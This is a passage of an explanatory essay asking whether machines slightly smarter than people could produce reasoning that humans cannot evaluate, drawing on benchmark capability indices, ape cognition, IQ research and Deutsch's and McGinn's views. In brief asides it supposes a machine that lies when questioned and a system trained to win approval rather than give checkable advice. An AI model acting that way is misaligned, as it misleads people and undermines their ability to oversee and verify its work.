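
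On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, a fitted equation that gives each model a single capability number accounts for 81 per cent of the variation. The number also tracks METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model can complete at a given success rate. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation, much as psychologists do to find g. That sum captured about half of the variation, and every benchmark in Epoch's published list had a positive weight.

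This agreement arises partly because developers train new models with more computing power and better methods, which makes them better than old models at nearly everything. Almost any two benchmarks with results from 2019 to 2025 will therefore put the models in a similar order, and Epoch AI warns that this inflates the correlations. Other researchers have not always found a single factor. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies of language models, one of which found a single general factor while the other found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

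The second-largest component in Epoch AI's analysis is small and only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but comparatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a colleague of the author identified the component at a glance as "Claude".

Epoch distinguishes two explanations for the common factor. One deep ability may underlie success on all the tests, so that a developer who improves it improves everything. Or many separate abilities may rise together because customers want them all and developers pay for them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but the difference matters for machines slightly ahead of us. If there is one deep ability, a machine that outdid us on the tests would probably also outdo us at untested tasks, whereas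 if there are many, its lead might not extend beyond what it was trained to do. Epoch takes the Claude component as slight evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

Even a perfect common factor would not settle how far apart the models are. Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* replies that the equal steps come from the curve chosen to relate scores to capability. The standard curve treats a rise in score from 50 to 73 per cent as equal to one from 73 to 88. Other curves can fit the scores just as well and would space the models differently, though the broad order of the models would hardly change.

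The index also has no true zero, so the percentage difference between two scores depends on the units chosen. In the units that Ho and colleagues first used, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.81, so GPT-5 looks 46 per cent more capable. For the published index, Epoch AI rescaled the numbers to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes GPT-5 look 15 per cent more capable. When the index came out, Epoch AI also found that a gain of 5 points went with a doubling of the time horizon. A model 5 points above GPT-5 would therefore score about 3 per cent higher while managing tasks twice as long, and neither figure is the correct measure of how much smarter it is.

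### Many kinds of thinking

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, objects to the idea of a scale. He calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence is a complex of many kinds of thinking. He invites readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and says there is no evidence that any such order exists. His examples of different abilities include a squirrel, which can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, something no person could do, and a pocket calculator, which is exceptionally good at arithmetic. He expects machines to think differently from us, and people to be tempted to call the difference "smarter".

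Which of two systems is smarter can depend on how much weight we give each ability. Suppose we score two systems out of ten on recalling facts, solving unfamiliar puzzles and planning. System A scores (9, 3, 6) and system B scores (6, 8, 5). If the three abilities count equally, B is smarter, with 19 points to A's 18. If recall counts double, A is smarter, with 27 points to B's 25. (The order changes once recall counts for more than 4/3 times as much as each of the others.) No experiment on A or B could show how much recall should count.

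But "meaningless" goes too far. A system C that scored (10, 9, 7) would beat A and B on every ability, so it would rank first whatever the weights. Kelly needs to show that no machine could beat people on every ability, as C beats B, and his argument here is weaker. He claims that a mind, like anything else that people make, has to trade one strength for another, so no single machine will do everything better than we do. If trade-offs were all that mattered, models that did better on one benchmark would tend to do worse on others, but Epoch found the opposite. Trade-offs probably still exist. Rich families tend to have both a bigger house and a bigger car, though each family has to choose how to divide its money. Similarly, a bigger training budget could raise all of a machine's scores, even if its makers had to choose how to spend it.

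Recent models look more like A than like C. In 2025, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than their equation predicted on a programming test. On a test that uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Google's Gemini models scored higher. Models differ from people much more than they differ from each other. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, tried to put both on Epoch's scale. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract visual puzzles and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. One number per test-taker cannot reproduce both patterns, so the researchers used four. The four numbers were far better at predicting scores that the researchers had held back.

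At the end of August 2026, the best models were ahead of every group of people on scientific knowledge, including committees of experts. On one chemistry test, the best model scored 81 per cent and experts in the field scored 43. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best model scored 95 per cent, experts scored 81, and a skilled person from outside the field scored 22, which is worse than guessing. On abstract puzzles, the best models had probably passed the average person but were still behind experts. On long, many-step computer tasks, they were just reaching the level of a skilled generalist.

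These comparisons are rough. The researchers had only 6 per cent of the possible scores, and they had to make assumptions, for instance that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at everything. In four of their ten runs, the model placed the groups of people differently, and the best AI systems were still below the average person on the puzzles. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* also says that the science tests reward breadth of recall more than the ability to do science.

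The unevenness may not last. If recent trends continue, the models will reach the experts' level on abstract puzzles by spring 2027 and pass the top human performers by the middle of 2028. A machine that led on every ability would be like system C. It would count as smarter than people however the abilities were weighted, but we still couldn't say by how much.

### Doing without the scale

Someone who thinks machines may soon reason beyond our judgement could accept nearly all of these objections and restate the claim without a scale. They could say that a machine could be so much better than people at the abilities needed to judge its work that people could not judge it.

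Suppose system A is a machine that proposes a new battery design, and system B is the engineer who has to decide whether to trust it. Which of them is smarter overall no longer matters. If finding the flaw in the design depends on remembering an obscure result in chemistry, the engineer is at a disadvantage, because she scores 6 for recall and the machine scores 9. She has the advantage if it depends on thinking through a situation nobody has met before, where she scores 8 and the machine scores 3.

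Kelly's squirrel example does not refute this version. This version also fits the capability gap better than the original, because that gap is a difference in ability on particular tasks. Researchers can measure some of the relevant abilities on a ratio scale. For example, a reviewer who finds 40 of the 50 errors planted in a set of proofs has found twice as many as one who finds 20.

The restated claim can keep part of the third premise. In the sums for A and B, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Some tasks do not allow this, because they need several abilities at once. A tenant who understands every word of her lease except "indemnify" may misjudge the whole agreement. If judging a machine's argument is similar, a small shortfall in one ability could spoil the judgement, even without a scale on which the machine is slightly ahead overall. Whether it is similar depends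 on the argument and on what help the judge can get.

The repair makes the argument much less general. The original conclusion was that once machines pass us, we can no longer follow their reasoning. The new claim has to be established separately for each kind of work. Evidence that machines are better than humans at recalling chemistry does not show that they are better at whatever it takes to judge a legal argument or an economic policy. Nor does a higher score on Epoch's index, unless one deep ability turns out to underlie the scores.

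It also gives up the part of the line that extends to the right of Einstein. On Yudkowsky's diagram, that part shows room for a machine as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees. Without the line, "as far beyond" has no clear meaning. A comparison with apes can still suggest how much a particular ability matters, but it cannot show where a machine would stand.

People can sometimes judge the work of a machine that is better than they are, just as someone who is worse at solving sudokus can still check the solutions. They fail as judges when their own abilities fall below what the job needs, and a machine can be well ahead of them before that happens. People can also pool their abilities. An engineer who cannot remember an obscure result can ask a chemist or look it up. Yampolskiy suggested in 2021 that a single system combining the machine skills of the day would outperform any individual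 person on average, but perhaps not humanity as a whole.

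## What the differences between apes and humans, and among humans, show

Without a single scale of intelligence, anyone arguing about smarter machines needs another way to measure how far apart two minds are. Differences in DNA look promising because geneticists can count them. Neil deGrasse Tyson bases a well-known argument on them, which the blogger Decaf retells. Our DNA differs from that of chimpanzees by about 1 per cent, yet we have rockets, poetry and mathematics, while they have simple tools and gestures. Tyson asks us to imagine beings who are 1 per cent beyond us in the same way. In 3AW's *Neil deGrasse Tyson tells Tony Jones how humanity could just be an alien experiment*, he concludes that "their simplest thoughts would be beyond the comprehension of the smartest humans."

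The argument has five steps:

1. About 1 per cent of DNA separates people from chimpanzees.
2. That 1 per cent produces the whole mental difference.
3. The mental difference is enormous.
4. Beings another 1 per cent along in the same direction would be as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees.
5. So their simplest thoughts would be beyond our best minds.

Tyson's argument is about aliens. Machines have no DNA, so it applies to them only if small changes in design make large differences to minds in general.

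### One per cent or fifteen

The first step is right by one way of counting. A human genome is a string of about three billion letters, each standing for one of four chemical building blocks. Geneticists line up the stretches that people and chimpanzees share and count the letters that differ. The Panda's Thumb's *Human and Chimpanzee* (2025) cites a 2018 comparison that put the difference at 1.27 per cent, or nearly 40 million letters.

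This count leaves out DNA that does not line up between the two species. Since they split, pieces of DNA have been lost, duplicated, flipped or moved to other chromosomes. In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) published nearly complete genomes for six ape species, including the repetitive regions that earlier studies had left out. They found that between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape genome has no simple one-to-one match in another species. For humans and chimpanzees, according to The Panda's Thumb, the unmatched part is 13.3 per cent, and adding the single-letter differences brings the total to 14.9 per cent. Some of this is because software aligns repetitive DNA poorly.

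Both figures can be correct because they count different things. If two species differ at one letter in a stretch of 60, and one species is missing a run of nine other letters, counting every affected position gives 10 out of 60, or 16.7 per cent. But one mutation probably removed all nine letters, so counting mutations gives 2 out of 60, or 3.3 per cent. Biologists who want to know how closely two species are related have good reason to count mutations. Why Evolution Is True's *Human and chimp genome comparison* (2025) calls "similar sequences" an ambiguous and sometimes meaningless notion.

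Tyson could accept the larger figure, but his argument would be much weaker. It is surprising that a 1 per cent difference in anything could separate us from chimpanzees, but a 15 per cent difference is less surprising.

### Why genetic distance is not mental distance

The second and fourth steps have a more serious problem, because they treat a difference in DNA as a measure of a difference in mind. If every unmatched letter counts, two chimpanzee genomes can differ by 8.8 per cent, and two gorilla genomes can differ by 13.8 per cent, which is more than the 13.3 per cent between a human and a chimpanzee. Technical problems may inflate the gorilla figure, but nobody thinks that the minds of two gorillas differ more than those of a human and a chimpanzee.

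Counting only single-letter differences in DNA is no better a guide to how different two species' minds are. By this count, humans differ from orangutans by 3.12 per cent. Chimpanzees must differ from orangutans by about as much, because humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived after the orangutan line split off. A chimpanzee's DNA therefore differs more than twice as much from an orangutan's as from a human's, though the chimpanzee's mind seems much more like the orangutan's.

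DNA is a poor measure because changes to it have unequal effects. Most of the genetic differences between people and chimpanzees lie outside the genes that code for proteins, as the geneticist Katie Pollard explains in Live Science's *Do humans and chimps really share nearly 99% of their DNA?* Much of this DNA does nothing, but some of it turns genes on and off, and a single change to that part can affect many traits. Some changes to the genes themselves may also have mattered a great deal. Yoo and colleagues list several genes found only in humans that other researchers have linked to the evolution of the frontal cortex.

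This helps Tyson's argument in one respect. If a few changes among millions account for most of the difference between ape and human minds, a small change in design can make a large difference to a mind. But it also undermines his fourth step, because the next 1 per cent would not have the same effect unless it happened to contain changes of the same rare sort. A 1 per cent genetic difference also need not be a step towards greater intelligence. Chimpanzees have been evolving for as long as we have since the two lines split, which Yoo and colleagues date to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, and they have accumulated their own share of the differences without developing mathematics.

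Like Yudkowsky's comparison of brain designs, the genome comparison is limited as evidence about machines because it concerns small changes in design rather than small leads in ability.

### What apes and small children can do

Comparing a chimpanzee with an engineer makes Tyson's third step, that the mental difference is enormous, seem obvious. That comparison also reflects the engineer's decades of schooling and the thousands of years her culture has had to work out what to teach her. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tried to compare the species before schooling had much effect. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia.

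Each participant did sixteen tasks, which took three to five hours in all. Ten dealt with the physical world. For example, an experimenter hid a reward under a cup, moved the cups around, and let the participant choose one. The other six were social. In one, the participant watched somebody solve a problem that was simple but not obvious, and then tried to solve it.

| | Physical tasks, correct | Social tasks, correct |
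|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | 33–36% |

The children and chimpanzees tied overall on the physical tasks. The children were better at working out from a noise where a reward was hidden, while the chimpanzees were better at adding quantities and raking in a reward with a stick. The children scored about twice as high as either ape species on the social tasks. If humans simply had more all-purpose intelligence, they should have led on both kinds of task.

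The tie is limited evidence of equal ability, because most of the chimpanzees were several years older than the children, and an adult human would presumably have beaten them at nearly everything. The experimenters were also human, which could have put the apes at a disadvantage on the social tasks, although these apes had grown up in close contact with people. The tests may also be too crude to detect differences in reasoning about the physical world. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons, which have much smaller brains than apes, got largely comparable results on the same tests. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens also performed similarly to apes. Either brain size matters little for the skills these tests are meant to measure,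 or the tests cannot detect its effect.

Even so, the results count against Tyson's fifth step. A chimpanzee can think that the grape is under the left-hand cup, just as we can, so it can think many of our simplest thoughts. By the same analogy, we should be able to think many of the simplest thoughts of beings as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees. Tyson could more plausibly say that their most difficult thoughts would be beyond us, but people could still use the simpler ones to help them judge what those beings said.

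### The chimpanzee who remembered numbers

A young chimpanzee called Ayumu seemed to beat people on one memory task. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa flashed five numerals on a touchscreen, then covered each with a white square. Participants had to touch the squares in numerical order. When the numerals were visible for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and university students both got about 80 per cent of the trials right, according to Science News Explores' *Primate memory showdown*. At 210 milliseconds, which is too short for the eyes to move around the screen, the students fell to about 40 per cent while Ayumu stayed near 80.

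Newspapers and television programmes presented this as a chimpanzee with a better memory than ours, although Ayumu had practised for a long time and the students had not. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) trained two people on the task, and both reached Ayumu's accuracy. Ayumu was also the only one of the six chimpanzees in the original project to do so well.

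Practice may not explain everything. Matsuzawa later reported about 80 per cent accuracy with eight numerals. In a 2023 experiment reported in *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, Ayumu and another chimpanzee took about 700 milliseconds to respond to a set of four numerals, whether the numerals had one digit or two. People without training took about 1,000 milliseconds for one-digit numerals and 1,500 for two-digit ones. But two other chimpanzees slowed down on two-digit numerals much as the people did, so the result may reflect the abilities of Ayumu and one companion more than those of the species.

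The two trained people matter more to the claim about machines than any advantage Ayumu may have. Someone who had seen only the first experiment might have concluded that humans could not match a chimpanzee's memory, when they only needed practice. Similarly, a person who cannot follow a machine's argument at first may only need practice.

### Why humans pulled ahead

Researchers disagree about why humans got so far ahead of apes, and the answer affects what the comparison implies for machines. The three main explanations are raw brainpower, language and accumulated culture, and all three could be partly right.

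Human brains are roughly three times as large as those of the great apes and use a great deal of energy, so they must have brought some benefit in return. According to the general intelligence hypothesis, a larger brain remembers more, learns faster and plans further ahead at every kind of task. This explanation best suits the argument about slightly smarter machines, since a machine with more of whatever a large brain provides could surpass us as we surpassed apes. But two-year-olds already have brains much larger than a chimpanzee's, and in the experiment by Herrmann and colleagues they did no better than chimpanzees at tasks with cups and sticks.

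Those researchers favor a cultural explanation. They argue that human children have a special gift for learning from other people, and that most adult abilities come from using it. Like Chollet, they think a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills. Adults can also fail when they lack the right cultural knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved beside Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a local fern, without preparing it as the Yandruwandha did. They were resourceful and had ordinary human brains, but they could not work out in a few months what the Yandruwandha had learned over generations.

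Some evidence suggests that culture also makes individuals better at thinking for themselves. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean ones. All the animals lived in zoos, so their surroundings were similar. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems. The cultural explanation predicts this, because a species with more chances to learn from others should evolve brains that are better at learning. However, the study compared only two species, and they differ in other ways.

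If the cultural explanation is right, one human differs from one chimpanzee largely because human groups have accumulated more knowledge than chimpanzee groups. A single machine slightly smarter than us would then have no great advantage, except that it could start from everything people have written down. A large population of machines that shared discoveries with one another might build its own culture faster than people could absorb it. People would lag behind because they lacked knowledge that they could be taught.

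Language is hard to separate from culture, because people pass on so much of their culture by talking. It also matters most for the fourth premise, that a mind cannot assess reasoning it could not have produced. Apes trained to use signs and symbols have learned to make requests, but none has been able to follow an explanation of why a skyscraper stands up. A chimpanzee cannot ask the builders of Urban's skyscraper anything, but people could question a machine and get answers in their own language. The chimpanzee's situation is therefore a poor guide to ours, even though the machine might explain badly or lie.

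### What evolution was selecting for

The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that the human lead over chimpanzees shows how progress generally works. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he pointed out that evolution was selecting chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for technology, science or the ability to build up a culture. So it is not surprising that fairly simple changes could make a chimpanzee far better at designing tools, since evolution had selected little for that ability.

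Christiano thinks AI developers will take the easy gains as they find them, because they are trying at every stage to make their systems useful for technology and research. That would leave few obvious changes that bring large improvements later, much as a cook who has timed every meal for ten years has less time left to save than one who has never tried to cook faster. He also notes that humans' advantage over chimpanzees is less striking at the things chimpanzees evolved to do.

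If he is right, the ape comparison is poor evidence for the third premise, at least for abilities that developers are deliberately trying to improve. The weak point in his argument is that developers may neglect an important ability. Suppose they train a system to write programs and answer questions, but never measure how well it combines ideas from distant fields. A simple change might then improve that ability enormously, much as a few changes to apes did. His argument also covers only sudden jumps. A hundred small improvements could still make a machine as different from us as we are from chimpanzees, though people would have a chance to keep up after each one.

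### One threshold or several

Many people who accept that apes cannot understand our best ideas still deny that we would be in the same position with smarter machines. They think language is a threshold that a species crosses only once. A speaker can combine a limited stock of words into an unlimited number of sentences, and use old words to define new ones. In their view, a creature that can do this can go on learning indefinitely, and a smarter one might learn faster or keep more in mind at once, but it would be doing the same kind of thing.

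The alternative is that there are several such thresholds and language is only the latest. Writing and the way we write numbers are candidates for even later ones. To multiply 47 by 36, a schoolchild with pen and paper breaks the problem into small steps and gets 1,692. Someone who had only the Roman numerals XLVII and XXXVI would find it much harder. These inventions let people think thoughts that had been out of reach, at least in practice. But a baby born 10,000 years ago could presumably have learned long division in a modern school, so people can cross some thresholds by learning, without a new brain. The strong version of the claim, that evaluation is impossible even with teaching and tools, requires a threshold that people could not cross by learning.

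Language was a threshold of that kind for chimpanzees, since no amount of teaching has taken them across it. We cannot tell from one case how many more thresholds there are, and our failure to imagine the next one is weak evidence against it, because no ape imagined language. It would also be odd if natural selection had stopped just after we crossed the final one. People have had written languages for only about five thousand years, too short a time for much further evolution, so we may be close to the least intelligent creatures that could have built a civilisation.

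Even if further thresholds exist, a slightly smarter machine is unlikely to be past one unless they are common or very near us. If there were only one more, somewhere in a long range of possible abilities, most small increases in ability would not cross it. The case for the claim would then depend on a guess about where that threshold was, because we cannot infer its position from the history of apes.

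### Thirty IQ points

Differences among people might be a better guide to a modest gap in intelligence than differences between apes and humans. According to a popular rule, two people whose IQs differ by more than about 30 points cannot really communicate. If that were true, even the best human thinkers might be unable to follow a machine only slightly smarter than they are.

The figure seems to come from the psychologist Leta Hollingworth, whose *Children Above 180 IQ* was published in 1942, after her death. She thought that a child who leads other children is likely to be more intelligent than they are, but not by too much. If the difference exceeds about 30 points, she argued, the others will not accept the child as a leader, or will stop doing so. This is quite different from claiming that they cannot understand the child.

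IQ points were also calculated differently at the time. Testers usually divided a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old with an IQ of 130 performed like an average thirteen-year-old, so a 30-point gap between two ten-year-olds represented about three years of development. Thirteen-year-olds have no trouble talking to ten-year-olds, though they may not want their company.

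The spread of IQ scores also counts against the popular rule. Adult IQs have a standard deviation of 15, so the differences between randomly chosen pairs of adults have a standard deviation of about 21, and around 16 per cent of pairs differ by more than 30 points. If people that far apart could not communicate, about one in six conversations between strangers would fail. Such failures may look rarer than they are because people tend to work and make friends with others of similar ability. But doctors, plumbers and parents talk to people of every level of ability and mostly make themselves understood.

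There is better evidence for a milder claim. In *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2017), John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Keith Simonton tested Simonton's 1985 theory that intelligence helps leaders solve a group's problems but also makes them harder for the group to understand. Simonton had calculated that the best compromise is about 1.2 standard deviations, or 18 IQ points, above the group's average.

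The researchers gave a short intelligence test to 379 mid-level managers at multinational companies in 30 countries. About eight colleagues rated each manager on how often they did what good leaders are supposed to do, such as setting out a vision or a strategy. After adjusting for personality, age and gender, the researchers found that ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then declined. This peak was close to what the theory had predicted.

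The lower ratings don't establish that colleagues failed to understand the cleverest managers, because the study didn't test their understanding. Those managers may have explained themselves badly, been bored by the job, or been less likeable. The study also didn't measure how good their strategies were. If the strategies were no better, the colleagues judged correctly. If they were better, the colleagues were misjudging people not much cleverer than themselves, which would support the weak version of the claim, that evaluation gets less reliable as the gap grows.

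The finding is mainly a reason to be cautious about judging a machine's advice by whether people approve of it. People may underrate advice from a system that reasons in an unfamiliar way. A company that trains its system to win approval could raise those ratings by making the system sound like someone with an IQ of 120, but the advice would be no easier to check.

### How wide the human range is

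Yudkowsky's diagram crowds all of humanity into a small part of the line. If ability were like that, steadily improving machines would go from beginner to champion level almost at once. The research group AI Impacts has collected histories of how long this took at particular tasks. Programs took nearly four decades to go from beginner level to beating the best human players at draughts, about half a century at chess, and at least thirty years at Go. Progress was faster in sorting photographs into categories, where machines went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in about three years.

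The range of human skill at board games was wide compared with how much programs improved in a year. It can be wide even though human brains are so alike, because much of it comes from practice. A grandmaster has spent thousands of hours on a game that most people play only occasionally.

The number of years machines take to cross the human range is only a rough measure of how wide that range is, because it also depends on how fast computers were improving and how many people were working on the problem. Crossings have probably become quicker as funding and computing power have increased. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab projects that models would take only about two years to go from the average person's level on abstract puzzles to that of the best performers. If faster progress shortens the crossing, that doesn't mean people differ less in their ability to solve puzzles.

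If the range of human ability is wide, a machine just above the top of it would be familiar in some ways. A good mathematician already works alongside people who are much better than she is. She cannot produce their proofs and may need a year to understand one, but she can understand it, unlike a chimpanzee looking at a skyscraper. The best mathematicians would be in roughly her position if a machine were slightly ahead of them. This assumes that the machine is ahead in the same way one mathematician is ahead of another, which is more plausible for a system that learned from human proofs than for one that worked out mathematics on its own.

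Most people are further down the range and already can't follow the best mathematicians, so they rely on experts who can. Once a machine passed the top of the range, the experts would need someone to rely on as well. How soon that became a serious problem would depend on how fast the machine moved through the range. If it took fifty years to go from beginner to champion and kept up the same pace, it would take five more to get ahead of the champion by a tenth of that distance. If it went from beginner to champion in two years, it would get that far ahead in about ten weeks.

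## Whether some reasoning is beyond human understanding in principle

A mathematician who is slightly behind the best people in her field can usually understand their proofs if she has enough time. Some philosophers and scientists believe there are ideas that no human could understand in any amount of time. If they are right, and a machine's reasoning relied on such ideas, people could never fully follow it. The physicist David Deutsch disagrees and thinks people can come to understand anything that has an explanation.

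### The case for limits

The philosopher Colin McGinn describes a mind as cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that theory. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) draws three conditions from his work. First, the obstacle must lie in the mind itself. People cannot observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, but this is not cognitive closure, because an alien in the same place could not either, however clever it was. Second, the obstacle must remain even with more time or money. Third, it must put the true theory completely out of reach.

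McGinn's main example is consciousness. He thinks some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience, but humans can never understand the explanation, much as a dog can never understand the properties of electrons. In his view, people understand things by breaking them into parts and finding laws for how the parts combine. This works for a molecule, but he thinks it fails for experience, which does not seem to be built out of brain cells the way a molecule is built out of atoms. He makes similar claims about free will and the self.

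Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that some truths are probably beyond human understanding. He compared our position to that of people with a permanent mental age of nine, who cannot come to understand Maxwell's equations of electricity and magnetism or the general theory of relativity. If everyone were like that, relativity would still be true, but no one could conceive of it. This comparison avoids a weakness of comparisons with apes, because people with a mental age of nine can speak and ask questions but still cannot understand relativity.

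Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, compares the limits of human understanding to a chimpanzee's. According to Michael Brooks's *The limits of knowledge* (2012), Rees says that a chimpanzee is not struggling to understand quantum mechanics, because it is "not even aware of it". He expects us to be similarly unaware of what we cannot understand, so the theories physicists are now struggling to find may not be the ones beyond us. Rees's *In the beginning* (2010) suggests that people will first get stuck on understanding very complex systems, above all our own brains.

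Vinge's example of a dog's mind running at high speed is meant to show that extra time would not make up for a poorer mind. He allowed that the dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up.

These comparisons make it plausible that a mind can have limits without knowing what they are. They do not establish that human minds have such limits, because the comparisons would look the same if people had crossed the last important threshold and apes had not. No one who argues for such limits has an example of an idea that is beyond us. McGinn can name a problem that he thinks we cannot solve, but he cannot state the solution.

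### Deutsch's argument from universal computers

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, asked Deutsch why he expects machines to be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. The main part of his answer goes as follows:

1. A brain can run any program. Someone with enough paper and patience can carry out any step-by-step procedure that a computer can, which makes her what computer scientists call a universal computer.
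2. Universal computers differ in speed and memory, but not in which programs they can run.
3. People can extend both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
4. Another being might have a special organ for some kind of insight. But the organ would only receive signals and send out others, so a device that computed the same signals could do its job, and a person could have one fitted.
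5. So people can reach any explanation that any other being can reach.

Deutsch calls a being of this sort a universal explainer. He accepts that people could not finish some computations within the age of the universe, but he regards this as a limit of speed and sees no other limit. Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?* quotes him as saying that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery."

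In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch adds that believing in things that only superhuman beings could explain amounts to believing in the supernatural. This is unfair to McGinn, who thinks that consciousness has an ordinary scientific explanation. General relativity would not become supernatural if everyone had a mental age of nine. The slogan that people can understand whatever can be explained is trivially true if "explained" means explained to a person. If it means explained by some being to another like itself, Deutsch has to show that people would understand the explanation too.

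The fourth step also seems to prove too much. Deutsch told Patel that an ape could have a fully human intellect if someone made intricate changes to its brain, neuron by neuron. No one would conclude from this that apes can understand quantum mechanics. Similarly, it would be odd to say that people can understand a machine's reasoning if they could do so only after surgeons had fitted part of the machine's mind into their own.

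Deutsch can reply that people, unlike apes, already have the right program. He thinks animals lack creativity, by which he means the ability to form new explanations. A wolf chasing a rabbit through an unfamiliar forest is running a very sophisticated inherited program, but it can't tell a story about the chase, as people can. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on the human program, because an ape's brain is probably a universal computer too, if someone could program it. No one knows how the human program works. Deutsch may be right that it can produce every possible explanation, but the first four steps don't show this.

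### Carrying out a computation without understanding it

In 1997 the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked a mailing list whether a dog's brain would become superintelligent if it ran fast enough. His half-joking answer, in *Genius dogs* (Bostrom, 1997), was that it could. He proposed teaching twenty poodles the basic operations of a simple computer, with coloured lights as inputs and a push of the paw as output. Someone would then copy their brains into an enormously fast computer, where the dogs would run up and down a long tape carrying out the instructions written on it. If a dog got bored and made a mistake, the others would outvote it. With the right instructions, Bostrom wrote, the dogs would perform "amazing feats of genius".

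Vinge's dog makes no intellectual progress, because it only thinks ordinary dog thoughts very quickly. Bostrom's poodles can make progress together because the intelligence is in the instructions they follow, but none of them would understand the result. If the instructions led to a proof about prime numbers, each dog would still know only about lights and paws.

A person could end up in the poodles' position. A language model produces each word by doing arithmetic on billions of stored numbers. In principle, someone could redo all of it by hand and get the same word. She would know that the machine had done the arithmetic correctly, but she might have no idea whether its answer was right. She would not even have checked the steps of its argument, because multiplying two stored numbers is not a step in an argument about a power grid, for example.

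Rees makes much the same objection to Deutsch. In an essay reprinted as Confluence's *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*, he agrees that any process is computable in principle, but denies that computing something amounts to insight. His example is the Mandelbrot set, an intricate shape that comes from a very short rule. The rule starts from zero, then repeatedly squares the current result and adds the number being tested. If the results stay within bounds for ever, the number is in the set. Testing −1 gives −1, 0, −1, 0 and so on, so −1 is in the set. Testing 1 gives 1, 2, 5, 26 and ever larger results, so 1 is not. The full set applies the rule to points on a plane rather than a line.

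Rees (2014) points out in *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding* that anyone who has learned some coordinate geometry can picture a circle from its equation, but nobody could picture the Mandelbrot set from its rule. Picturing something is only one way to understand it, though. Descartes observed that nobody can picture a thousand-sided polygon clearly enough to tell it from one with slightly fewer sides, yet schoolchildren can work out its angles. Mathematicians have also proved a good deal about the Mandelbrot set, including that it is all in one piece, which is far from obvious in a rough plot. Rees is right that running the rule does not bring understanding, but the Mandelbrot set is poor evidence that some things are beyond understanding, because people came to understand it by other means.

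### What a finite brain can do

The first step of Deutsch's argument assumes a person with unlimited paper and patience, which no real person has. Suppose a machine produces an argument with a billion steps, each of which a person can check in ten seconds. Checking the whole argument would take her about 317 years without a break, or about 950 years at eight hours a day. A team of a thousand people could finish in a little under a year, but no member would have checked more than a thousandth of it. The team would also make about a thousand mistakes, even if they made only one in every million steps.

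A computer that checked a million steps a second would finish in 17 minutes. Deutsch would count this as people using a tool to extend their speed, which is fair for checking the steps. It is less clear that a tool can extend understanding too. A person who reads "all steps valid" on a screen learns that the conclusion follows, but is no better able to explain why.

People usually cope with long arguments by compressing them. Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time takes 99 additions. A pupil who notices that the numbers form fifty pairs that each add up to 101 (1 and 100, 2 and 99, and so on) gets 5,050 with one multiplication. She also understands the sum better than someone who has done all the additions. If every billion-step argument could be summarized this way, the limits of human memory would matter much less.

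Some mathematical facts have no such summary. Brooks describes a number called omega, which the mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined as the probability that a randomly chosen computer program will eventually stop. Its digits are so irregular that no short rule could generate them. But there is no pattern for a machine to find either, so omega gives it no advantage over us. The troublesome case is an explanation that a machine can hold in memory all at once but people cannot, and that nobody can shorten or divide into parts that make sense separately.

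Such explanations may well exist, but it is harder to say how common they are. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought the pessimists exaggerated, pointed out that people have long added to their brains with conversation, books and letters, and now do so with computers. Engineers design airliners this way, and perhaps none of them understands every part of the plane. A wing designer can rely on a few figures for the engine's weight and thrust without knowing how the engine works. But this depends on the engine and the wing being fairly separate. If every part of a machine's plan depended on every other part, a team of people who each understood one part might not understand the plan.

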